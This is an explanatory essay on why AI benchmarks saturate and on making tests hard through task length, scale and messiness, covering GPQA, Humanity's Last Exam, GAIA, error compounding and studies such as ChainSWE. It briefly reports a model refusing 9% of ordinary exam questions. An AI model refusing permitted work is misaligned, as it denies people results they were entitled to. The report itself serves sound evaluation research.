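# Making AI Tests Hard Through Length, Scale and Mess Instead of Specialist Knowledge

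## Why test authors look beyond specialist questions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems and compare the scores. A task might be a chemistry question with a single right answer or a faulty program that the system has to repair. Most current benchmarks test language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In the simplest format, the model reads a question and writes an answer. Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent might open files, run code, look at the result and decide what to do next.

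A benchmark is useful only while systems get some of it right and some of it wrong. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems score too high for the results to distinguish between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020 that covers subjects from history and law to genetics and astronomy. The best score that year was 43.9%, by OpenAI's GPT-3, compared with 25% for blind guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Differences that small could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

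When tests become saturated, researchers write harder ones, and for some years that meant more specialised ones. That approach has now run into problems, and some test authors have turned to tasks that an ordinary professional could do but that are long, involve a large body of code or documents, or come with unclear instructions.

### The old recipe and how far it got

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, describes the recipe behind most of these tests in its essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). The tasks are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, and a human expert can do the work within several hours and better than the machine. Specialist questions, which are short but hard because answering them takes deep knowledge of a field, fit this recipe perfectly. In May 2026 Epoch AI declared the recipe obsolete, with GPQA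 as the emblematic case.

GPQA, short for "Google-proof" questions and answers, is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in November 2023. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question, and the best GPT-4-based system got 39%. Scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, but o1 did not saturate the test. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that GPQA became saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after it came out. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported a score of 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, the subset of questions on which the experts agreed most.

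Models improved faster in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced problems. It launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, in September 2026, and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not from quite the same test, because Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from correct answers no longer being marked wrong, though corrections alone cannot explain a rise from 5% to 98%.

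The third test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), is the strongest evidence of the three against the view that specialist questions are finished. Its creators gathered questions from specialists across the world and excluded those that the leading models of the day could answer, so the low scores at launch were partly a result of how the questions were picked. The public set has 2,500 questions, including one about how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), o1 led at launch with 8.3%, while human experts score about 90% in their own fields. Within weeks, Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends five to thirty minutes gathering and combining information. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, still below the 50%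 that the exam's creators had thought models could plausibly pass by the end of 2025.

Later scores are higher but harder to compare. A summary of Anthropic's own testing, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code. For the second figure, Anthropic blocked web pages that discuss the exam, and a second model read every transcript and marked down answers copied from such pages. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, even though the model refused 9% of the questions.

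In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. By late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. The rise from 65% to 80% doesn't measure progress alone, because the question set also changed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, had estimated that around 30% of the original exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team confirmed part of this. So the original exam stayed hard partly because a system could only be marked correct on some questions by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Even so, HLE-Diamond is not saturated, since the top two systems are eight points apart and both score below the human experts' 90%.

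### Easy for people, hard for machines

Mialon and colleagues published *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, in the same month of 2023 as GPQA, but took the opposite approach. They complained that test authors kept aiming at what is hard for people. Their own questions were conceptually simple but fiddly, and required browsing, reading files and combining several findings. One was to look up how many patients a particular clinical trial had enrolled, as listed on a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. The team sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and different tools a person needed rather than on specialist knowledge.

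That gap was enormous, but it has mostly closed on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) collects 544 everyday prompts, some with pictures, that people find straightforward. In one, the task is to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In November 2026 the top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. The paper also groups the prompts into families of four similar ones to measure how consistently models succeed. The top five models solved at least one prompt in every family, and on average they solved all four in 85.8% of families.

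Kelly and colleagues present this as a hidden weakness in reliability. It is one, but most of it follows from arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, four in a row succeed about 89% of the time, so the measured figure is only a little below what the single-try scores already imply. Even this gap is closing. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months, and invites the public to send in questions that models still get wrong. Epoch AI suspects that such slips matter little in practice, since a system that makes one during a larger job will often catch it.

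What survives from GAIA is the thought that a task can be hard because there is a lot of it.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for building tests that way runs as follows.

1. Specialist questions that defeat AI systems are running out.
2. Length, scale and messiness make tasks hard without specialist knowledge.
3. Ordinary professionals can write and check such tasks.
4. The difficulty lasts long enough to repay its cost.
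5. Failing such tasks shows a lack of something that matters.

Length is the number of separately checkable stages in a task that must all succeed. Scale is the amount of code, documents or data around the task. Messiness covers unclear goals, conflicting or irrelevant material, late or missing feedback, and actions that can't be undone. For example, a bookkeeper might have to match two years of invoices against bank records kept in three formats, with one month missing and no instructions from the manager about what to do about it. A trainee could do any single step, but the whole job could still go wrong at many points.

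The argument depends more on some premises than on others. If premise 5 is false, the other four support only a test that is reliably hard for no good reason, like copying out a telephone directory by hand. Premise 1 is less essential, even though it comes first. Anyone who cares whether AI systems can do a bookkeeper's job has a reason to test them on it, even if chemists could always stump them. Premise 1 adds urgency, because it implies that test authors have to turn to long, messy tasks next, rather than treat them as one worthwhile kind of test among several.

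### Are specialist questions really running out?

The three tests above suggest that specialist questions still defeat AI systems, usually for one to two years. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider set of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used for their models. It called a benchmark saturated once any model family reached 80% accuracy, and 27 had passed that mark. Of the 25 that had not, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024.

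The recency of the unsolved tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone publishes a new benchmark that models already ace. The older tests are better evidence. Only two from before 2024 remained unsolved, and both involve images or video. The 80% threshold for calling a test solved is rough, though. HLE-Diamond has just crossed it and still separates the leading systems easily, and MMLU stayed informative for a time after passing it. Deveci and Ataman also found that tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension had been solved most often, and tests of programming and tool use least often. That fits the argument, although their data stop in 2025 and coding scores have climbed steeply since.

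Model rankings already give less weight to specialist questions. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the description of methods published by the ranking company Artificial Analysis, listed GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. About 60% of the weight in the company's main index now goes to tasks in which a model uses tools to produce office documents, operate business software, change a code base or work at a command line. Developers' advertising has also moved away from specialist questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam is among them. However, companies choose charts that make their models look good, so they have little reason to include a saturated test.

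The index still includes specialist questions. HLE-Diamond has 10% of the weight, and the hard subset of CritPt, a collection of research-level physics problems, has another 10%. People are still writing specialist questions that models fail, so the claim that such questions are running out should be split into two separate claims.

There is strong evidence that any given set of specialist questions eventually stops being a useful test. The evidence that the supply of new ones is drying up is thinner and partly indirect. One reason to expect a shortage is that a question's author has to know the answer and someone else has to be able to check it, so the questions can't go beyond what people already know and can agree on. Error rates may reflect how close authors have come to that limit. Errors affect about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, perhaps 30% in two subjects of Humanity's Last Exam,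 and 42% in FrontierMath. Researchers counted these errors in different ways, so the rise is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if fewer people can spot mistakes in harder questions.

Specialist questions may also have been the wrong kind of test. Humanity's Last Exam, quoted in a University of Sydney article (2026), states that high accuracy would show expert performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The article also criticizes developers for cramming for such exams. Adding more specialist questions would solve neither problem.

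### Other ways out

Even if the old approach to writing tests no longer works, length, scale and mess are not necessarily the only replacement. Epoch AI proposes giving up any one element of that approach, and longer tasks are one of four options.

Images are the easiest way to make a test hard without specialist knowledge. At a staff retreat, the Epoch AI team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, photographed them, and asked AI systems to find the step in the instruction manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while the team's rough trials suggest that a person could do the task in well under half an hour. The team tried only one piece of furniture, on one afternoon, and made no proper human comparison. On a larger scale, Kelly and colleagues also found that models struggle with images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong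 answers in their everyday exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Epoch AI reckons that one person can still make a worthwhile benchmark of this kind in a week, which no one says about long tasks.

A second option is to accept work that is hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges marked AI-written proofs by the criteria they apply to the contestants. Epoch AI likes this model because it uses a practice that people had refined over decades instead of a new grading scheme. An AI system could similarly submit a paper to a conference, an article to a law review or a story to a writing competition. This approach relies on human judgement, which is slow and in short supply, and Burnham concedes that some academic fields are short of reviewers.

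Test authors can also use problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Optimisation tasks, such as speeding up a numerical program that people have already tuned, work too because they have no top score. Such sets escape the limit on the old recipe, because the author no longer needs to know the answer. But good problems with solutions that a program can verify are hard to think of, and once somebody publishes a solution, it may enter the training data of later models. AI systems are also making progress on such problems. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, though this is the company's account of its own product.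 For the argument in five premises, this option matters because it still relies on specialists to stump AI, though it asks more of them than writing exam questions did.

Longer tasks are the remaining option, but Epoch AI does not assume they will stay hard for AI models. One kind of long test fills a model's working memory with data and requires the model to keep track of all of it at once. On GraphWalks, a test of this kind, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored under 40%.

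Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form than stated. Short, text-only, automatically graded questions that experts can answer and AI systems cannot are becoming scarce, and each new batch stays difficult for only a year or two. This is a good reason for test authors to try other kinds of questions, but not a reason to choose length, scale and mess in particular, since questions with pictures are cheaper to make and unsolved problems are harder to exhaust. The case for long, large and messy tasks depends on the later premises, above all the claim that they resemble work that people need done.

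### Can benchmarks keep up at all?

Some researchers doubt that any of these options will help for long, because benchmarks take so much money and time to build. Anson Ho, the host of Epoch AI's podcast, put their case to his guests. FrontierMath took a great deal of effort and approached saturation within a year or two. Good benchmarks now cost millions of dollars, and if a team spends six months building one while the models improve, the test may be obsolete on the day it appears. This has nearly happened at Epoch AI itself. Tom Adamczewski, who builds a benchmark called MirrorCode in which agents rewrite existing programs, says that models have already saturated many of the tasks from the project's early phase.

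Longer tasks raise the cost further. METR, a research group, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need, and it pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish those times. Lee calculates that having one person do a 160-hour task once would therefore cost at least $8,000, assuming a good programmer is free for a month.

The optimists on the podcast accept that costs are rising. Burnham suggests comparing the benchmarking budget with the revenue of AI companies, which is rising too. Adamczewski points out that many people can work on adding tasks in parallel, and guesses, with much hesitation, that AI tools already make him about twice as fast. Their strongest evidence is GPQA, which was written before reasoning models existed and remained useful for a year after they arrived. Burnham would also have teams publish a few trial tasks early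 to see whether models solve them, instead of polishing a large set in private for half a year. He argues that a new benchmark can be made as long as somebody has a task that they want an AI system to do and can't get it to do in half a day of trying. There is no shortage of such tasks yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard the institute sets for an employee.

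Part of this dispute is about what a benchmark is for. Burnham argues that even a test that models saturate on release is valuable, since it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. That is right for somebody deciding which system to buy or describing what AI can now do. Safety work uses the same tests for a different purpose. AI developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, and the simplest way to show this is a low score on a test that requires them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated the tests that the company had previously used to rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher's work. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not do this.

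A safety team can conclude very little from a high score, because a model may pass the test and still lack the ability. A low score is useful only if the next model doesn't score much higher within months. The team therefore needs tasks that stay difficult, whereas a buyer can use benchmarks that soon become too easy. This makes premise 4 a much more demanding claim for the safety team than for the buyer.

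## How the number of steps makes a task hard

Premise 2 is that length, scale and messiness can make a task hard without specialist knowledge. Length is the easiest of the three to analyse, because much of its effect is arithmetic. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step will still make one somewhere if the task has enough steps. Experiments are needed to show whether agents also fail long tasks for other reasons.

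### Three meanings of "longer"

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, separates three effects that usually occur together when a task gets longer. The first is error compounding. A longer task may have more stages, and all of them must succeed, so there are more chances to fail even if no stage is harder than before. Second, the added stages may be harder in themselves. The third effect is history dependence, in which later stages become harder because of what the agent did earlier. Its earlier work can leave faults in the files, clutter the record of the run or bury the original instructions.

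The bookkeeper who matches two years of invoices against bank records could run into all three. Twenty-four months give more chances for a slip than two. Some of the extra months might include payments in foreign currencies, which are harder to match. And a payment assigned to the wrong customer in March will make April's totals wrong, even if the April work is careful.

If long tasks are hard because they contain harder stages, then length is not the source of the difficulty, and the test may require specialist knowledge after all. If errors merely compound, premise 2 is true, but short tests could already reveal the error rate. A long test measures something that short tests miss only if performance at a step depends on what happened in earlier steps.

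*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight. The number of actions an agent actually takes is a poor guide, because an agent that keeps failing takes more of them. A long task doesn't necessarily need a large context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that the software around a model can get it through a very long task within a small window by summarising earlier work. METR measures length by how long a task takes a person, but two jobs that each take an hour may have very different numbers of stages.

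### Why small error rates add up

Take a task with n stages that must all succeed. Let q₁ be the chance that the agent completes stage 1, q₂ the chance that it completes stage 2 once stage 1 is right, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of completing the whole task is the product:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If every stage has the same chance p, whatever happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake, this becomes pⁿ.

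Suppose an agent has to rename one hundred functions in a code base, and no rename affects any other. If it gets each rename right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all one hundred right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per rename, the chance is about 90%. The table shows how quickly the chance falls for other rates. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the equation to show that the chance of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) stages, where p is the success rate per stage. The table's last column uses this formula.

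| Success per stage | All of 4 stages | All of 20 stages | All of 100 stages | Stages at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 1% | about 0% | 4 |
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the task it can manage ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a short test. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect with a job that needs no expertise. They asked leading models of 2025 to look up and add as many numbers as they could in one answer while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one slip in roughly 9,800 additions and Gemini one in 540. So premise 2 is true of length in at least this simple sense.

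If the only effect of length is that errors compound, requiring a perfect run makes a task harder without giving the test author more information. If the two renaming agents each attempt 20 copies of the hundred-rename task, the better one should finish about 18 without an error and the other about 7. Scoring each agent's 2,000 renames individually should show about 2 errors for the better agent and 20 for the other, which separates them at least as well.

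The same arithmetic applies to premise 4, that the difficulty lasts. If an agent cuts its error rate tenfold, its success rate rises from 37% to 90%, and the task's author needs a thousand renames to bring it back to 37%. That is easy if a program can generate the stages, but a lot of work if a professional has to write each one.

All-or-nothing scoring can also hide how much of a task an agent completed. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports results for models that direct a body through a series of physical subtasks. On episodes with more than ten subtasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 82% for progress but finished only 45% of the episodes.

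The product formula gives the wrong answer when it is applied to stage success rates averaged over a whole benchmark. Suppose that half of the tasks consist of four stages that an agent always completes, and half of four stages that it completes half the time. The average stage rate is 75%, so the formula gives a completion rate of 32% for four stages. In fact the agent finishes every easy task and 6% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Peng and colleagues therefore advise multiplying the stage rates within each task, then averaging over tasks.

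### What a check changes

The formula pⁿ assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but programmers run their code, see an error message and fix the line. If an agent makes an error with probability e, a check catches it with probability c, and the agent then repairs it with probability r, the remaining error rate is e × (1 − c × r).

For the hundred renames, e is 1%. If tests catch nine in ten errors and the agent always repairs the ones they catch, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of completing the whole job correctly rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent gets half of its repairs wrong, 0.55% of renames stay wrong and the chance of success is 58%. With reliable repairs, good tests therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the agent's own error rate, so a task's author can make it much easier or harder just by deciding whether the agent may run the tests.

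An agent can also shorten the task. Peng and colleagues note that one shell command may modify hundreds of files. An agent that writes a small script for the renames has one or two chances to fail instead of one hundred, and its renames will probably be all correct or mostly wrong. The 37% prediction applies to an agent that works by hand. Repetition alone is therefore a weak way to make a test hard, at least for agents that can program.

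Models don't always check their own work well. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify and recalculate their running total before each new addition. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text used up their context window sooner, and their performance then collapsed faster. Qwen3 models that reason at length hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

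Agents also ignore evidence that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions from GAIA and a similar test. The error behind the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are weaker because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation and because the sample contains only failures. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, Claude placed the error's origin earlier than the step they had marked as decisive, though this fits the study's aim of finding the earliest fault. Runs in which an agent noticed its error and recovered are missing, so the data don't show how often checks work, only that failed runs often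 lack them.

### Dependency depth

The many stages of the renames don't depend on each other. Changing how a company's software stores customer addresses takes only four stages, but each builds on the one before. The programmer first changes the schema, which defines the fields the database holds, then the storage code that reads and writes those fields, then the interface through which other programs request the data, and finally the client, the program that customers see.

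Dependency depth is the number of stages on the longest such chain. The hundred renames have a depth of 1 and the migration a depth of 4. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting depth alongside the number of stages.

The product formula does not include depth. Four stages at 99% each give 96%, so by that measure the migration is far easier than the renames. But depth makes mistakes harder to trace and fix. If a test at the very end catches a missed rename, the fix takes a minute, but if it exposes a wrong schema, the agent has to redo the storage code, the interface and the client as well. A wrong schema may also pass its own check and cause trouble only two stages later, where it looks like a fault in the interface. A hundred agents could split the renames, each starting fresh, but whichever agent does the last stage of the migration has to build on the results of the first.

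Still, depth and history dependence don't always occur together. Even independent renames share a context window if one agent does them all in one run, so by the ninetieth the record of the earlier ones may distract it. To separate the effects, Peng and colleagues propose crossing the two factors. A test author would write shallow and deep tasks, each in an easy-stage and a hard-stage version, and compare tasks that match in number of stages and measured success on single stages. For example, an explicit migration with strong intermediate checks would be deep but easy at each stage, while a set of independent repairs with ambiguous error messages would be shallow but hard.

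### The horizon residual

Agents' success on a long task says little about why they fail until one knows what their success on the stages would predict. Peng and colleagues propose a number for the difference. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by observed success:

residual = ln(P expected / P observed)

In their example, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds on each 80% of the time when it starts from a clean state. Its predicted success rate on the full task is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four repairs in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. The agent then succeeds about a quarter as often as its stage results predict.

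To measure how the number of steps affects difficulty, the researchers divide the task into stages, each with its own test of success. For each stage they save a checkpoint, a state of the files in which all earlier stages are correct, and run the agent from it many times. They multiply the stage success rates to predict how often the agent will complete the whole task. After making this prediction, they run the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, on the whole task from the beginning. If the task has branches, or if the agent can go back and retry, multiplying the rates no longer works, and they need to simulate how the agent moves between states.

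A positive residual means the agent does worse in a full run than its stage results predict. If the residual is close to zero, compounding errors alone account for the failures. A negative residual means the agent does better in the full run, perhaps because it learns from feedback, notices its mistakes or finds that one fix helps with the next. The ratio is most useful when the predicted success rate is well above zero. If both rates are tiny, one or two lucky runs can change it a lot.

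Even the four-repair example needs many runs. With 20 runs from each checkpoint and 20 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate error formula gives a standard error of 0.71, so a residual of 1.41 is only just distinguishable from zero. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 0.32. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, which also take longer.

The residual shows that there is a mismatch but not what caused it. In the example, the agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, long output from its tools may have distracted it, or it may have lost sight of the goal. The cause could also lie in the measurement, if the agent got more total time when it started each stage afresh or if the program that judges success makes mistakes. Splitting the residual into a term for each stage only shows where a problem appears. Peng and colleagues imagine terms of 0.2, 0.5,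 0.6 and 0.1 for four repairs. The largest term means that success on the third repair fell from 80% to 44%, but the damage may still date from the first repair.

Finding the cause requires an experiment. For example, a researcher who suspects that the long record of the run is the cause can clear it between stages, keep everything else the same, and check whether the residual shrinks.

### Two objections to the measure

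The number of stages in a task depends on how it is divided. One person might split a repair into finding the bug and fixing it, while another treats it as a single stage. In principle this choice doesn't change the overall success rate, because the chain rule gives the same product for any division. If an agent finds the bug 90% of the time and fixes 89% of the bugs it finds, it completes about 80% of repairs, whether the repair is counted as one stage or two.

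In practice it does make a difference, because a checkpoint can give the agent hints. An agent that starts at the second stage learns where the bug is, or at least gets files in which somebody has already found it. Suppose this help raises the rate of successful fixes from 89% to 95%. The predicted success rises to 85.5% per repair and 53% for four repairs, and the residual grows from 1.41 to 1.68, even though the agent has not changed. A finer division may give the agent more help, which makes the full run look worse by comparison.

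Checkpoints can also mislead when an agent's solution to stage 2 is valid but doesn't fit the official starting point of stage 3. The separate results then don't correspond to any possible run.

Peng and colleagues accept these points. They recommend that researchers publish how they divided the task, repeat the calculation under several reasonable divisions, and test versions that name the stages as well as versions that state only the goal. Researchers should then draw a conclusion only if the sign of the residual stays the same throughout. This is sensible, but it multiplies the work in an already laborious procedure, and the paper contains no experiment. None of the studies it reviews had carried out the whole procedure by July 2026, though the existing experiments each cover part of it.

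### Experiments that change the history

Sinha and colleagues isolated history dependence most cleanly. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in the test, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy per turn dropped as the run went on, so compounding alone can't explain the failures.

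The researchers then wrote the history themselves, filling in the model's earlier answers with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm by itself. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect with the same history. But as the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in these large models. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will also continue a text full of mistakes.

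Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seem to work out each turn without looking back at their old answers. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may matter less today than the main result suggests. The task is also artificial, since a few lines of code would solve it. To see whether something similar happens in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that agents looked to be repeating their own errors in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

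*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable test built from 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects. The bugs form 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, in which the fixes touch overlapping parts of the code. Seven models worked on the chains in two conditions. In one, the agent began each bug with the developers' correct fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the other, it had to build on its own earlier fixes, good or bad. The share of bugs fixed was 58.9% in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

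| Place in the chain | Fixed, with correct earlier fixes in place | Fixed, with the agent's own earlier fixes in place |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The middle column shows that later bugs were no harder in themselves. Compounding does not explain the drop either, because having more bugs does not by itself lower the average fix rate per bug. The agent's earlier work made later bugs harder to fix, mostly because that work was incomplete. Where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single shared file, earlier fixes that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by about nine to one. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely helped, with 36.9% of bugs fixed. Jin and colleagues conclude that the damage was already in the code and that a longer memory could not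 undo it.

Jin and colleagues also count 318 of the 663 later failures in the simplest setting as caused by the chain, because the same model fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. This figure is less reliable, because an agent that fixes a bug six times in ten will often succeed on a second attempt whatever the state of the code. The gap between the averages is better evidence, although the choice of chains may have widened it. The researchers kept only chains in which a strong model could fix more than half of the bugs from correct code, which left more room for scores to fall.

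Results for whole chains look quite different. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own work. A 58.9% success rate on each of three bugs compounds to 20.4%, so compounding explains nearly all of the failure to finish a chain. A rough horizon residual from the two chain figures is ln(20/17), or about 0.16, which is much smaller than the 1.41 in the invented example. Most of the bugs that agents failed to fix because they built on their own work must have been in chains they would not have finished anyway.

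The history effect in these data is large for a company that wants as many bugs fixed as possible, but it hardly matters for a test author who gives credit only for complete chains. That author could have predicted the result from a set of single bugs.

### Longer streams of work

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, studied longer sequences. They reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, groups of code changes that together reach one goal, and mapped which milestones depend on which. Agents either took on each milestone separately, starting from the official state of the code, or worked through the whole sequence, building on their own earlier changes. The score combines how much of the new functionality works and how much of the old functionality the agent left intact. On separate milestones, leading models scored over 80%. On the whole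 sequence, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones.

As with the single bugs in ChainSWE, compounding cannot produce this gap, because the score per milestone would stay at 80% if the milestones did not affect each other. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they increasingly broke code that had worked before. These faults accumulated faster than the agents could repair them and eventually stalled later milestones. Peng and colleagues report that the size of the effect varied by project, and that one agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn, a machine learning library. They also note that nobody has multiplied the separate scores along the dependency map, so the two headline figures do not yet give a horizon residual. Deng and colleagues worked out the map from the project's history, partly with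 an AI model, and an agent that solves a milestone in its own way may not need the same prerequisites.

### Tasks of graded length

Wang, Bai and colleagues built their benchmark, HORIZON, by lengthening tasks step by step to see how agents were affected. In some task families they inserted extra steps that no agent could skip, such as another permission check on a computer or another filter in a database query. In others they joined several independent tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

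In HORIZON, the number of steps alone did not predict where agents broke down. Simulated robots could fail after a handful of steps, while web agents stayed reliable at similar counts. Planning mistakes and memory lapses made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew. An AI model labeled the failures, and it agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Two humans agreed less, at 0.61, which suggests that the categories are somewhat unclear. The larger problem is that the researchers did not test agents on the added steps alone. A longer task may be harder because of its length or because the new steps are tricky, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

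*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Meta-led study, tested models as assistants that see what a person sees and tell them what to do. A second AI model plays the person, who acts in a simulated house or workplace. The person completed all 120 tasks with an ideal assistant and none without an assistant. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 41.7%. Its success rate was 85% on tasks that call for one decision, such as choosing the cheaper of two offers, but 25% on planning and 20% on step-by-step guidance, such as clearing a laboratory of 14 chemical bottles and some broken glass.

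The researchers then related success to task length, measured by the number of actions the task takes with an ideal assistant. Success fell quickly as tasks got longer, most of all for guidance and planning. This measure doesn't count an agent's unnecessary actions as length, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer tasks also have more objects to misread. Misperception and forgetting together made up 70% to 86% of the first errors, depending on the model.

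In one small experiment, the researchers tried to separate these causes by giving three of the models a hidden notebook to record events for later turns. Success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on tasks that require remembering where something went or what somebody left open. On planning tasks, it fell by 5 points for two models and stayed the same for the third. Each category had only 20 tasks, so 5 points is a single task and the losses mean little. But if forgetting were the main reason long planning tasks are hard, the notebook should have helped with them too.

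## Whether the time people need predicts what AI systems find hard

Many test designers measure a task by human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by its number of stages. Human time is easy to understand, but writing longer tasks makes a test harder only if AI systems tend to fail the tasks that take people longer.

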